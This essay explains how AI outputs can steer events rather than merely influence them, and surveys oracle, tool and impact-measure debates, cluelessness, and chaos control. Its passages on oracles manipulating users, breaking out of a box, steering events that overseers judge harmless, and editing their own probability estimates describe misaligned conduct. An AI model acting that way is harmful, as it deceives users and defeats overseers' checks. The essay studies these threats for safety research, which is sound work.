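# Steering and mere causal influence in the effects of AI outputs

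## Affecting the world and steering it

An AI system that answers questions changes the world, because people read the answers and act on them. It may merely influence events, as a falling branch does, or it may steer them by choosing outputs for the effects they will have. AI safety researchers worry mostly about steering, since a system that steers can repeatedly push towards the same result, including one its users would reject if asked.

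An assistant might tell a user at three in the afternoon that it will rain at five, so she leaves the office at four instead of six as planned. On the tram she gets talking to a stranger, and a year later they run a business together. A second assistant, whose operator earns a commission on umbrellas, could give her the same forecast in the same words. All the same events would follow, but the second assistant would be doing something the first was not.

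### Three grades of influence

An output has *causal influence* on an event if the event would have gone differently without it, whether or not anyone could have known. By that standard, the forecast influenced both the early departure and the business. It also influenced who got her seat on the six o'clock tram and many later events, because small differences grow in a chaotic world (whether such butterfly effects cancel out in expectation is a separate dispute). A random string of letters on her screen would also have influenced many events.

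*Foreseeable influence* is the part of an output's causal influence that shifts the probabilities of a stated predictor with stated information. Write $o$ for the forecast, $o_0$ for silence, $E$ for some event and $I$ for what the predictor knows. The foreseeable influence on $E$ is then

$$P(E \mid do(o), I) - P(E \mid do(o_0), I).$$

The "do" means that the comparison sets the output directly and leaves everything else as it was. Without it, the calculation would be wrong, because people who receive rain forecasts also tend to see dark clouds, and the clouds alone send some of them home. If the forecast raises the chance that she leaves at four from 15 percent to 55, it has a large foreseeable influence on when she leaves. But as far as the assistant can tell, the chance that she meets this particular stranger is tiny either way.

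How surprising the meeting is depends on the stated predictor. A tram company with travel-card records might know that the stranger takes the ten past four every weekday, and would then find the meeting much less surprising. The surprise also depends on how the event is described, since she was almost certain to share a tram with some stranger.

*Steering* is producing an output because of its expected effect, so that a different expected effect would have led to a different output. A single forecast cannot show whether an assistant steers, because the test is how its output changes when the user's reactions or the weather change. Suppose the weather is the same, but this user reacts to news of rain by staying at her desk until the shops shut, so she won't buy an umbrella. The plain assistant still forecasts rain at five o'clock, while the umbrella assistant says something else or nothing.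 If instead her reactions are the same but the sky is clear, the plain assistant stops forecasting rain, while the umbrella assistant may well continue. The umbrella assistant's original forecast was true, so steering is different from lying, though lying will sometimes help a system steer.

The plain assistant might also be able to predict that she will leave at four, but that does not mean it is steering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a whole design on the idea that a system can honestly forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing the answers to get those effects. A *side effect* is an effect that was no part of the reason for choosing the output, even if the system foresaw it. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of intention to distinguish side effects from intended effects precisely.

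An effect is *aimable* for a system that could predict it well enough to bring it about on purpose, whether or not it does so. The early departure is aimable for both assistants, and the business partnership is aimable for neither. Evidence about what a system could aim at is weak evidence about what it does aim at, and the reverse is also true. An excellent forecaster with no stake in the outcome could bring about many effects on purpose but doesn't try to, while a crude program that maximises clicks is constantly aiming at an effect it may rarely achieve.

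Bengio and colleagues suggest that an outsider could detect intention statistically, by checking whether a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. High umbrella sales in a wet November wouldn't show that a forecasting system was steering sales, because honest forecasts of rain sell umbrellas too. High sales through a month of clear skies would be better evidence.

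### From the output to the world

The forecast can affect what happens in the street only if its words reach the user and change what she believes, her belief changes what she decides, and her decision changes the event. A system that aims at the event has to predict each of these steps correctly.

For the first link, the system needs information about its *channel*, the means by which its outputs reach the world. Here the channel is a line of text on one phone, which she may not look at before four. Internet access is a far wider channel, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a system on a sealed-off computer has one, because it can act through its human operators. The system also needs a *recipient model*, an ability to predict how this reader will respond to different messages. Her response depends partly on whether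 she trusts forecasts and whether she has already heard one on the radio, since a message that repeats what she already believes changes nothing.

The second link requires the system to know what the user wants and what she is free to do. If she has a meeting at half past four, she will stay and get wet even if she is sure it will rain. The third link requires the system to know about the world beyond the user, such as the tram timetable, the opening hours of the umbrella stall at the stop, and who else is travelling.

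Some invented figures show how the links combine. Say the forecast raises the chance that she expects rain from 10 percent to 90. Expecting rain raises the chance that she leaves at four from 10 percent to 60, and leaving at four raises the chance that she passes the stall while it is open from 10 percent to 90. If each step depends only on the one before it, the shifts multiply:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

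With one sentence, the umbrella assistant can raise the chance that she reaches the stall by 32 percentage points. For the stranger, the first two factors are the same, but the assistant has no information about which tram the stranger takes, so as far as it can tell, the last factor is zero and so is the product. Knowing the user better would not change this. A system that can't predict its influence on one step in a causal chain can't steer the final effect, at least if it sends only one message and can't observe the result and try again.

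### Oracles, tools and agents

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Both weather assistants are oracles. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an *agent* as a system that would change its behaviour if its behaviour affected the world differently. Only the umbrella assistant is an agent. A system can be both, because "oracle" describes the channel it acts through and "agent" describes how it selects what to send through that channel. Much of the confusion in the early debate seems to come from treating the two words as opposites.

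In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues similarly divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, by which they mean preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives a certain class double weight does. The researchers argue that a system needs all three ingredients to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would address most of that danger. Restricting a system to giving answers reduces its affordances but does not change any goals it may have.

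In this debate, a *tool* is a system that works out which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the idea to a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The debate became public the following year, when Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

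### Is an AI that only informs people thereby safe?

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AI in a 2012 paper, which the institute's researchers cited for the view that a machine that only answers questions carries dangers of its own. The central worry is that if a system has a goal that depends on the state of the world, and can affect the world only through its answers, it will pick answers that serve the goal. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a motive to gain control by manipulating users through the content of their answers, and fear that a highly intelligent one would be very good at it. The worry applies even to an oracle whose only aim is accuracy, which Rubi and Johannes consider in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. If traders trust its stock forecasts, a forecast of rising prices makes them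 buy and a forecast of falling prices makes them sell, so either forecast comes true, and something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives. An oracle that takes its own effects into account could also raise its score by making the world more predictable, and a world without free human beings might be very predictable. Gwern adds a milder example, in which the oracle nudges its users towards easy and useless questions.

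Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, argued that the oracle literature assumed what it needed to show by picturing an agent in a box, with a drive of its own that its keepers must contain. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver, because nothing in it gains if the driver takes the route. In his account, an agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity given a fixed set of data and then executes it, while a tool makes the same calculation and summarises the result in a readable form. Nearly all existing software keeps these steps separate, so he expected that programmers of a general AI could write the second step as a report. Such a system may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no cause to expect deliberate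 deception. If it needed more data, its output could state this and explain why, and a person would decide.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the institute's best-known researcher, questioned the word "summarise". When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer to "why?" is a search tree with billions of branches. To summarise it well in a few sentences, the system must model the user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose on that basis. Displaying the summary is then an action chosen for its effect on the user, and someone must specify which effect to aim for. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which fulfils the prediction and removes the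 disease at no cost. If the system is scored on how good the result is instead of how accurately the user understands, it may tell a falsehood that leads to a good result. If it is scored on the user's happiness, it has reason to recommend drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain, and he allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, but he objected that the English instruction "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" does not specify a program.

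Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A forecast of "rain at five" leaves little room to choose what to say, but an answer to "Should I move to Lisbon?" leaves a lot, and a system that makes those choices by predicting its reader's reactions is steering through text. Karnofsky was right, though, that a calculation about the world need not include its own effect on the reader, a point the reply mostly passes over. One commenter on Karnofsky's text noted that a tool might predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if the program displays the plan. The weather assistant, for example, might work out whether its user will get wet if she leaves at six, or what she will do if the screen shows "rain". A tool can steer only if it makes the second kind of prediction, and whether it then does so depends on how it selects its words.

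Karnofsky's forecast about software has held up less well than the distinction itself. He expected that the reporting step would not steer users, because programmers would write it by hand, as they do for a map. The makers of chat assistants instead train that step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training strengthens whatever they prefer, which Bengio and colleagues describe as rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on the evaluators. The process that produces the summary therefore selects for effects on readers. Commercial pressure also worked against Karnofsky's forecast. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a retrospective on the dispute, highlights Gwern's reply that AIs limited to computation in support of humans would be less intelligent and less efficient. An unchanged tool can also become part of an agent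 if a user keeps asking it what to do next, does it, and reports back what happened.

Yudkowsky conceded that he had made little progress in trying to say precisely how much safety people gain when an AI's plans must pass through a human being.

### The claim that only aimable influence matters

One way to fill that gap is to suppose that the human matters as a link that the system has to predict. This leads to the strong claim that only influence a system can aim matters for safety. No system can choose an output for an effect it cannot predict. If the assistant's words led to the business partnership, they might as easily have prevented it, and nothing in the assistant favored either outcome. Effects like that are very unlikely to cause a disaster that takes many coordinated steps.

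The 2026 safety argument of Bengio and colleagues relies on a distinction close to the one between steering and mere causal influence. It covers harms that chance alone could not achieve, which would require a long run of misleading but mutually consistent answers. It leaves out misuse and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. That scope is reasonable for a theorem but may be too narrow for safety in general, since a bad weather forecast can lead to a sailor's death even if nobody intended it. The claim is still wider than it first looks, because it includes every effect a system *could* steer, including foreseen side effects.

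Whether the claim holds depends first on how much of its effect on the world an AI system can steer. If people are hard to predict and the world beyond them is harder, the probability that a chain of effects goes as planned falls quickly with each link, and even a hostile oracle could do little on purpose. But how much can be steered depends on what the system can predict. A system with the tram company's records could aim for a meeting that would be pure luck to everyone else, and more capable systems with more data will be able to steer more.

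Whether a system steers the world also depends on what makes it aim at anything. Bengio and colleagues suspect that aims come from imitating human writing, which may pass on human drives, and from training that rewards effects. On training, *AI Safety* (2026) sharply distinguishes current frontier models from a predictor whose training ignores what its predictions cause after deployment. Whether an assistant aims at effects would hardly matter if it could predict very little, but it would matter more than almost anything else about the system if the assistant could predict its user's next few moves.

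## Why unpredictable effects cancel out in expectation

An answer from an AI system can cause a hurricane, in the sense that the hurricane would not have happened without it. But if nobody can tell whether the answer will cause a hurricane or prevent one, the two possibilities offset each other, and the chance of a hurricane stays the same. Such effects cancel *in expectation*, meaning in the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes, though a hurricane that does happen still does damage. The claim that only aimable influence matters depends heavily on this cancellation, and people who agree about most of the physics have disagreed sharply about whether it works.

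### The sneeze and the hurricane

The dispute began with *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong in which Armstrong proposed a way to make an AI do less. He imagined an AI whose goal is to have up to a thousand paper clips and whose only action is to write the code for a second AI. The code travels down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The first AI forecasts the world in which the code arrives and the world in which it doesn't, and is penalized for the difference. To make the forecasts comparable, it groups together worlds that agree on a long list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage flowing through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. An AI that took over the planet to secure its thousand clips would change many of those measurements.

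Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this AI would exert enormous power. Anything it did would disturb the weather, so it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto its old course. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who went on to work on AI alignment, suggested counting only the effects outside a sealed box over the next hour. Yudkowsky replied that even transistors switching inside the box would eventually alter the weather outside. In his example, someone asks an oracle whether a computer program ever halts. The oracle answers "YES", reading the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, so it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

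Christiano answered that the penalty compares probabilities in the AI's own beliefs. Countless other small events affect the hurricane as much as the sneeze does, and the AI doesn't know how they will turn out, so it considers the hurricane exactly as likely after the sneeze as before. The oracle therefore has nothing to undo. He compared this to a coin he would flip the next day. His actions before then might change how it landed, but they would not noticeably change the odds.

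A technical note in Armstrong's post already specified that the AI must estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. If each of a hundred coastal towns has a 1 in 100 chance of a hurricane this year whether or not the AI runs, subtracting town by town gives zero everywhere, so an AI penalized for changes in each town's risk incurs no penalty. But running the AI reshuffles the weather, so on average about one town suffers a hurricane it would have escaped, and about one escapes a hurricane it would have suffered. An AI penalized for the expected number of towns whose fates change would therefore incur a penalty of about two for doing anything at all, and Yudkowsky's oracle behaves like that AI.

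A commenter called Wedrifid objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane only reflects somebody's ignorance, and that in the actual universe the sneeze does prevent the storm. Wedrifid then offered an effect that an oracle could predict. This time the program halts only if a certain theorem is true, so answering "YES" completes a proof. The researchers have not noticed that the theorem is a missing step in applied physics, which leads to a new technology for producing energy. The oracle knows enough about psychology and economics to narrow down what people will do with the technology. Refusing to answer may be worse, because the researchers would learn from a refusal that the answer is important. Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and said that a single predictable case like this was enough to defeat the hope that all butterfly effects cancel out.

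Unlike the hurricane, the energy technology follows from "YES" through a chain in which the oracle can predict every link, much as the umbrella stall followed from the rain forecast. Wedrifid's example shows that one bit of output can have a large foreseeable influence, which Christiano had not denied. His scheme measured impact only before anyone read the answer, and he was very sceptical that anyone could stop an AI from choosing the answer itself maliciously. Yudkowsky then asked, fairly, what the impact measure added to an AI that cared only about the next hour, could output only a few bits and would then be blown up. Christiano called the measure a formalisation of "stay in the box" and said he had kept arguing only to show that butterfly effects were no objection to it.

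### The parity model

Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as depending on the *parity* of a million small events, so that the hurricane occurs exactly when an odd number of them happen. Changing any one of them flips the outcome, so each has as much causal influence as anything could have. We can use this model to see how much of that influence is foreseeable.

In a simple hypothetical case, a hurricane follows if exactly one of two events happens, a sneeze or the flap of a butterfly's wings. A forecaster is 90 percent sure that the butterfly will flap. The chance of a hurricane is then 90 percent without the sneeze and 10 percent with it, so the sneeze lowers the chance by 80 percentage points. If the forecaster has no idea what the butterfly will do, the chance is 50 percent with or without the sneeze. The sneeze no longer changes the forecast, although it still determines whether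 the hurricane happens.

With more inputs, let $p_i$ be the chance that the forecaster misjudges input $i$, and suppose that the errors are independent. The forecaster gets the parity of these inputs right if the number of errors is even. Call the probability of an even number minus the probability of an odd number the forecaster's edge, $e$. One more input leaves the parity of the errors alone with probability $1-p$ and reverses it with probability $p$, so the new edge is $(1-p)e - pe = (1-2p)e$. Flipping one's own input therefore shifts the probability of the event by

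$$\Delta = \prod_{i=1}^{n} |1 - 2p_i|.$$

With 100 other inputs, each equally hard to judge, the results are as follows.

| Chance of misjudging each input | Shift from flipping one's own |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 2 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.82 |

As a forecaster's knowledge improves, the same push goes from giving it no control over the event to giving it nearly full control. Most of this change comes late. A forecaster who is right about 90 percent of the inputs is well informed by ordinary standards but has no usable influence, so anyone who tested an AI at that stage would find nothing to worry about. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would give the AI nearly full control.

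Christiano had written that learning about one input is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid replied that any information at all about every other input is enough, which is strictly true, since the product is zero only if one of its factors is. Christiano answered that "not much" was a fair description of a number like $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. To get a shift of one half with a parity of a million inputs, a forecaster could misjudge each input only about once in three million times.

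Christiano said that his argument needs only an event that is sensitive enough to many inputs, so it doesn't matter that real hurricanes are not parities. He also thought that some inputs are random for everyone. If quantum events affect the weather and nothing can predict them, they put factors of zero into the product however clever the forecaster is. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, likewise notes that in chaotic systems, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, a little initial uncertainty makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence. In a fully deterministic world, Christiano's argument would rest on the limits of computation instead. He cited Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem that the parity of many bits is far harder to compute than any single bit if each bit is somewhat hard to compute.

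All of these limits matter only after some time. Quantum noise, for example, has to grow first, and it won't have affected a tram due in ten minutes. The forecaster in the model also gets only one push, but a system that can keep watching and correcting may control a chaotic process with far less knowledge.

### A penalty on changes in probability

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned the proposal into a general formula. The AI maximises

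$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores its performance on the task, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts. They cap $u$ but not $R$, so that no success at the task can pay for a very large impact. The comparison is with a world in which the AI never came on. To make that world a real possibility, the start signal passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write $X$ if the signal arrives and $\neg X$ if it does not. One candidate for $R$ is

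$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|,$$

where $V_w$ lists the values that millions or billions of chosen variables take in world $w$. Their examples of variables include the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Details that are not on the list cost nothing, so the atoms of the US president may sit slightly to the left of where they would have been.

Suppose that $u$ cannot exceed 1 and $\mu$ is 10. A modest plan that gets 0.5 on the task and has an $R$ of 0.01 scores 0.4, which is better than the zero for doing nothing. A takeover that gets the full 1 but makes one otherwise improbable future almost certain has an $R$ near 1 and scores about −9. Because $R$ is the maximum difference, an AI could keep it small while changing almost everything, by shifting a little probability in each of very many combinations of values. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest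 that softer versions of the measure could also work.

Armstrong and Levinstein test the idea with an example in which an AI cooks breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They hold that the breakfast should count as low impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung so close a race. The breakfast had complete causal influence on the result but almost no foreseeable influence, provided the AI could not tell which way apricots would sway him. They add in a footnote that limits on an AI's ability to predict events help separate small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones, because an AI that has trouble predicting an event will give it similar probabilities with and without itself.

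The effects stop canceling out as the AI learns about the voter. Suppose it knows that he has the deciding vote, and that Alice has a 60 percent chance of getting it if he eats apricots and a 40 percent chance if he eats the biscuits he would otherwise have had. Serving apricots now changes her probability of winning by 0.2, and at $\mu = 10$ the penalty for that is larger than the maximum reward for the task. The penalty is the same whether the AI wants Alice to win or just thinks apricots are healthier, because the measure depends on whether the AI can foresee an effect, not on whether it intends it.

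An oracle poses a special difficulty because its answer is itself an impact. Even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or philosophy, and Armstrong and Levinstein concede that there may be no setting of $\mu$ at which the AI does something useful but nothing dangerous. They propose exempting the message from the penalty. The AI then compares a world in which it sent message $O$ with one in which a random generator happened to produce the same $O$, and is penalized only for other differences. This blocks every route to influence except the text, which they say can still be very dangerous.

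Armstrong and Levinstein have a more hopeful variant for advice whose success people can check later. An AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a year later the AI's owners announce whether that stock beat all the others. The AI must keep its impact low compared with a world in which a stock picked at random turned out to be the best, a one-in-a-thousand chance. It can make a lucky result much more likely, but it must not bring about a world that luck could not have produced. They also warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' outputs, which they call a patch for that one problem.

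### Impact measures in a chaotic world

Yudkowsky's oracle did too much because it tried to undo every butterfly effect, but an AI could also do too much because butterfly effects make its impact penalty meaningless. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a penalty based on how far the AI's actions move the molecules of the atmosphere. Every possible action eventually moves all of them, so every action gets the maximum penalty. The penalty then gives the AI no reason to avoid steering the molecules toward its goals, for instance by creating a hurricane over a chosen target. Testing might not reveal this flaw, because a weak AI with a simple model of the world would believe that most of its actions affected very little, and would limit its effects until it understood physics better.

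Counting only foreseeable effects still counts an aimed hurricane, since aiming it raises the chance that it strikes the target. But the choice of events to count also matters. In a test case from this debate, an AI is asked to cool a data centre. Ordinary cooling moves hurricanes around unpredictably. The AI could instead direct the same number of hurricanes at industrial countries, so that they stop emitting the gases that warm the planet. Penalising the total number of hurricanes would not distinguish the two plans, but penalising each country's risk would.

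In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), Alex Turner, who had proposed an impact measure himself, asked other researchers why they doubted such work. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, listed butterfly effects among her main concerns. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People deal with this by holding themselves responsible only for easily predicted effects. Krakovna warned that giving an AI the same exemption might encourage it to cause butterfly effects deliberately. The easiest remedy she saw was to limit the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

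Her warning does not apply if the AI uses the same model of the world to plan and to calculate its penalty. To cause a butterfly effect on purpose, the AI must predict the effect, and that prediction also changes the probabilities in its penalty. The danger arises when the penalty relies on a cruder model than the planning does, and crude models are the easiest for designers to inspect.

Daniel Filan raised a different doubt that better forecasting would not remove. Any computer that does something important gives off heat and changes the timing of what people do, so different people meet and have different children. He found it hard to see how a measure could separate the important changes from the rest without a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it, and anyone with such a description could teach the AI human values directly. In a later interview with Krakovna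 on his podcast AXRP, Filan asked what distinguishes a butterfly that alters next year's weather from a person who aims a hurricane at a major city, apart from people caring about the second. Krakovna agreed that a measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values.

Foreseeability separates Filan's two cases without appealing to values, because the butterfly raises no particular city's risk and the person does. But it cannot rank effects that are all foreseeable. The warm air above a computer is as predictable as a broken vase, and only human preferences make the vase matter more. Krakovna suggested in her answer to Turner that an AI could preserve options instead of outcomes. Because of chaos, the worlds with and without the vase will differ in countless other ways, but whatever those differences are, breaking the vase makes it harder to have an intact one.

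### Cluelessness

Moral philosophers have the same argument about human actions. James Lenman's version, published in 2000, starts from actions that affect who comes to exist. Someone who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), such actions typically have massive and inscrutable consequences, and many seemingly trivial actions help to cause them. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, leaves people with no idea what to do.

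In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) replied by separating simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as whether to drive to the shops today, for every story in which driving leads to a distant disaster, there is an equally believable one in which staying at home leads to it. If $A$ is the act and $C$ the disaster, then $P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid \neg A)$, so the distant effects make no difference to the decision. This is Christiano's answer about the sneeze. It relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman distrusted that principle, and it can indeed lead to contradictions. If a cube has sides of at most 2 centimetres, indifference about the length gives a 1 in 2 chance that the side is under 1 centimetre, while indifference about the volume gives 1 in 8. Greaves argues that reasoning from indifference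 is much less troublesome than Lenman thought, and in the driving case it is hard to find another appealing way to divide up the possibilities.

In a complex case, the reasons on each side do not mirror each other. A donation that saves children from malaria will affect family sizes, population growth and perhaps politics. There are specific arguments that each effect is good and others that it is bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them, so setting the probabilities equal would be a guess. Unlike the hurricane, which was a simple case, Wedrifid's energy technology is a complex one, because cheap energy has consequences of many specific kinds.

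Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Perfect symmetry is certainly rare. A person who drives to the shops adds a car to the road and so, on average, delays other people slightly more than someone who stays in. The unpredictable effects then cancel only approximately, and the remainder has to be compared with the effects the person foresees. But huge stakes alone do not change the comparison. If an act certainly saves one life and is equally likely to add or subtract a million others, its expected value is still one life. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, makes this reply and adds that consequences nobody can track still matter.

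The cancelling so far assumes that a life saved makes up for a life lost. Many critics of consequentialism hold instead that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for conferring benefits. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen showed in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that, on this view, the effects no longer cancel. Suppose that, over the centuries, one drive to the supermarket causes a thousand deaths and prevents a thousand others, and that a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented. The total is −1,000, so it would be better not to drive, and better not to do much of anything. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this as absurd, and the response they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long-term future.

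The driver in this argument is like the AI that is penalized for every fate it changes on the coast, because both add up the harms before subtracting anything. Someone who believes in a duty not to harm could avoid paralysis by applying the duty to risks instead of outcomes. The drive raises the risk of death for a pedestrian on the route, whom most people think the driver should worry about, but does not noticeably raise it for any distant person the driver could name.

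### Unknown size and unknown direction

Effects cancel in expectation when their direction is unknown, not simply because they are hard to predict. Suppose 100 voters each toss a fair coin to choose between Alice and Bob, and one more person votes for Alice. The extra vote decides the election if the others split 50 to 50, which happens about 8 percent of the time, so it raises Alice's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points compared with a vote for Bob. In the parity model, 100 inputs this unpredictable would reduce the last person's foreseeable influence to exactly zero. The vote's effects don't cancel because an extra vote for Alice can never hurt her, whereas a sneeze may be as likely to stop a hurricane as to start one.

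The distinction answers an objection in Arbital's entry that a penalty on foreseeable effects might let an AI release poison if it did not know who would be hurt. If the poison gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, no individual's prospects change much, but the chance of at least one death is 63 percent. This harm does not cancel, even though nobody aimed at the victim. An AI that counts total deaths will foresee it, but one that checks named individuals one by one may treat it as negligible.

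A would-be manipulator also needs small causes whose effects have a known direction. The statistics blog post *More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences* contrasts the butterfly effect with a style of psychological research in which a trivial intervention has a large, consistent and predictable effect on people. Both involve a small cause with a big result, but a manipulator could use only the second to steer people.

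### Whose probabilities?

Whether an effect cancels depends on who is assigning the probabilities. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, doubts the foundations of any theory that judges an act by what would in fact have happened otherwise, and he considers objective and subjective probabilities among the possible repairs. With objective probabilities in a deterministic world, every event has a chance of 0 or 1 and nothing cancels, which is roughly what Wedrifid had in mind. With subjective probabilities, the effects of a sneeze can cancel for an observer who can't predict them, while an observer who can predict them could use the same sneeze to steer the outcome.

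What an AI can steer depends on its own beliefs, but its overseers may have only theirs to go on. Suppose that an event depends on the parity of 101 inputs and the AI controls one of them. The overseers misjudge each of the other inputs with probability 0.1, and the AI misjudges each with probability 0.001. The overseers will calculate that the AI's choice changes the event's probability by about 2 parts in 10 billion and approve it as harmless, even though the AI can get the result it wants about 91 percent of the time. They could not detect this from any one choice, but they might from a record of results if they knew which result the AI wanted. In 20 similar events, the AI would get that result about 18 times, and a fair coin would do that well in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20 tosses.

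Relying on the AI's own beliefs also has a drawback. An AI that is penalized only for the effects it foresees can reduce its penalty by not looking for them, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if it modifies its own module for estimating probabilities. One of their alternatives uses an ideal forecaster with unlimited computing power. They compare a low-impact AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record, so that nobody today can tell whether the person existed. An ideal forecaster with all the data might always find some trace of the AI, so they measure how large a random sample of the future's data it would need to tell, at odds of ten to one, whether the AI had been running. If the AI had rebuilt the world, a tiny sample would be enough. But no real AI can compute what the ideal forecaster would conclude, so it has to estimate that with the same module it might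 modify.

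## How small pushes can control a chaotic system

Measuring a chaotic system more precisely lets a forecaster predict it further ahead, but each improvement in precision extends the forecast only a little. Researchers have still controlled chaotic systems with very small pushes, using forecasts that soon go wrong. They measure the system, push it, and measure again before the errors have grown. An AI that gives one written answer cannot do this, so chaos limits it much more than it limits an AI that can keep measuring and pushing the system it is trying to steer.

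### The prediction horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the standard example of chaos in 1963. His model is a drastically simplified description of a fluid heated from below, with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The system's path looks like a butterfly when plotted in three dimensions. The system circles in one wing, then the other, switching at irregular intervals. Two runs that start in almost the same place stay together for several orbits and then end up in different wings.

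On average, a small initial error $\varepsilon$ grows to $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, where $\lambda$ measures how chaotic the system is. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead a given predictor can do better than the long-run average. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$, the horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

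In the Lorenz model, $\lambda$ is about 0.9 per time unit, and an orbit takes about 0.75 time units. A forecaster who knows the present state to within 0.3, and tolerates an error of up to 10 (a little less than half the distance between the centres of the wings), can predict about 3.9 time units ahead, or five orbits. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only 2.6 time units, because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 20 orbits. For the weather, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit at about ten days, after which historical averages predict better than simulations.

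A deliberate push slightly changes the system's state, so its effect grows at the same rate as a forecast error. The instability that ruins the forecast therefore lets a weak controller have a large effect if it acts early and in the right direction.

### Keeping the butterfly in one wing

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this observation into a method of control in 1990. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular orbits that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. In their method, a controller waits until the system comes near one of these orbits, then holds it there with a tiny adjustment on each pass.

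Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried a related idea as a first step towards controlling the weather. One run of the Lorenz model stood in for nature, and the aim was to keep it in a single wing. The controller had a perfect copy of the equations but no access to nature's true state. It repeated the following cycle about nine times per orbit:

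1. It measures all three variables, with a typical random error of 1.4 in each.
2. It combines the measurements with its earlier forecasts to update three slightly different estimates of the present state. The resulting estimate is typically off by 0.32.
3. It runs the model forward from each estimate, for four orbits in the main version of the experiment.
4. If none of the three forecasts crosses to the other wing, it does nothing. If at least one crosses, it takes one that crosses and one that stays, and calculates the difference between them. If all three cross, it looks for an older forecast that stayed.
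5. It scales this difference to a small fixed size and uses it to push nature at each of the next seven time steps. Then it measures again.

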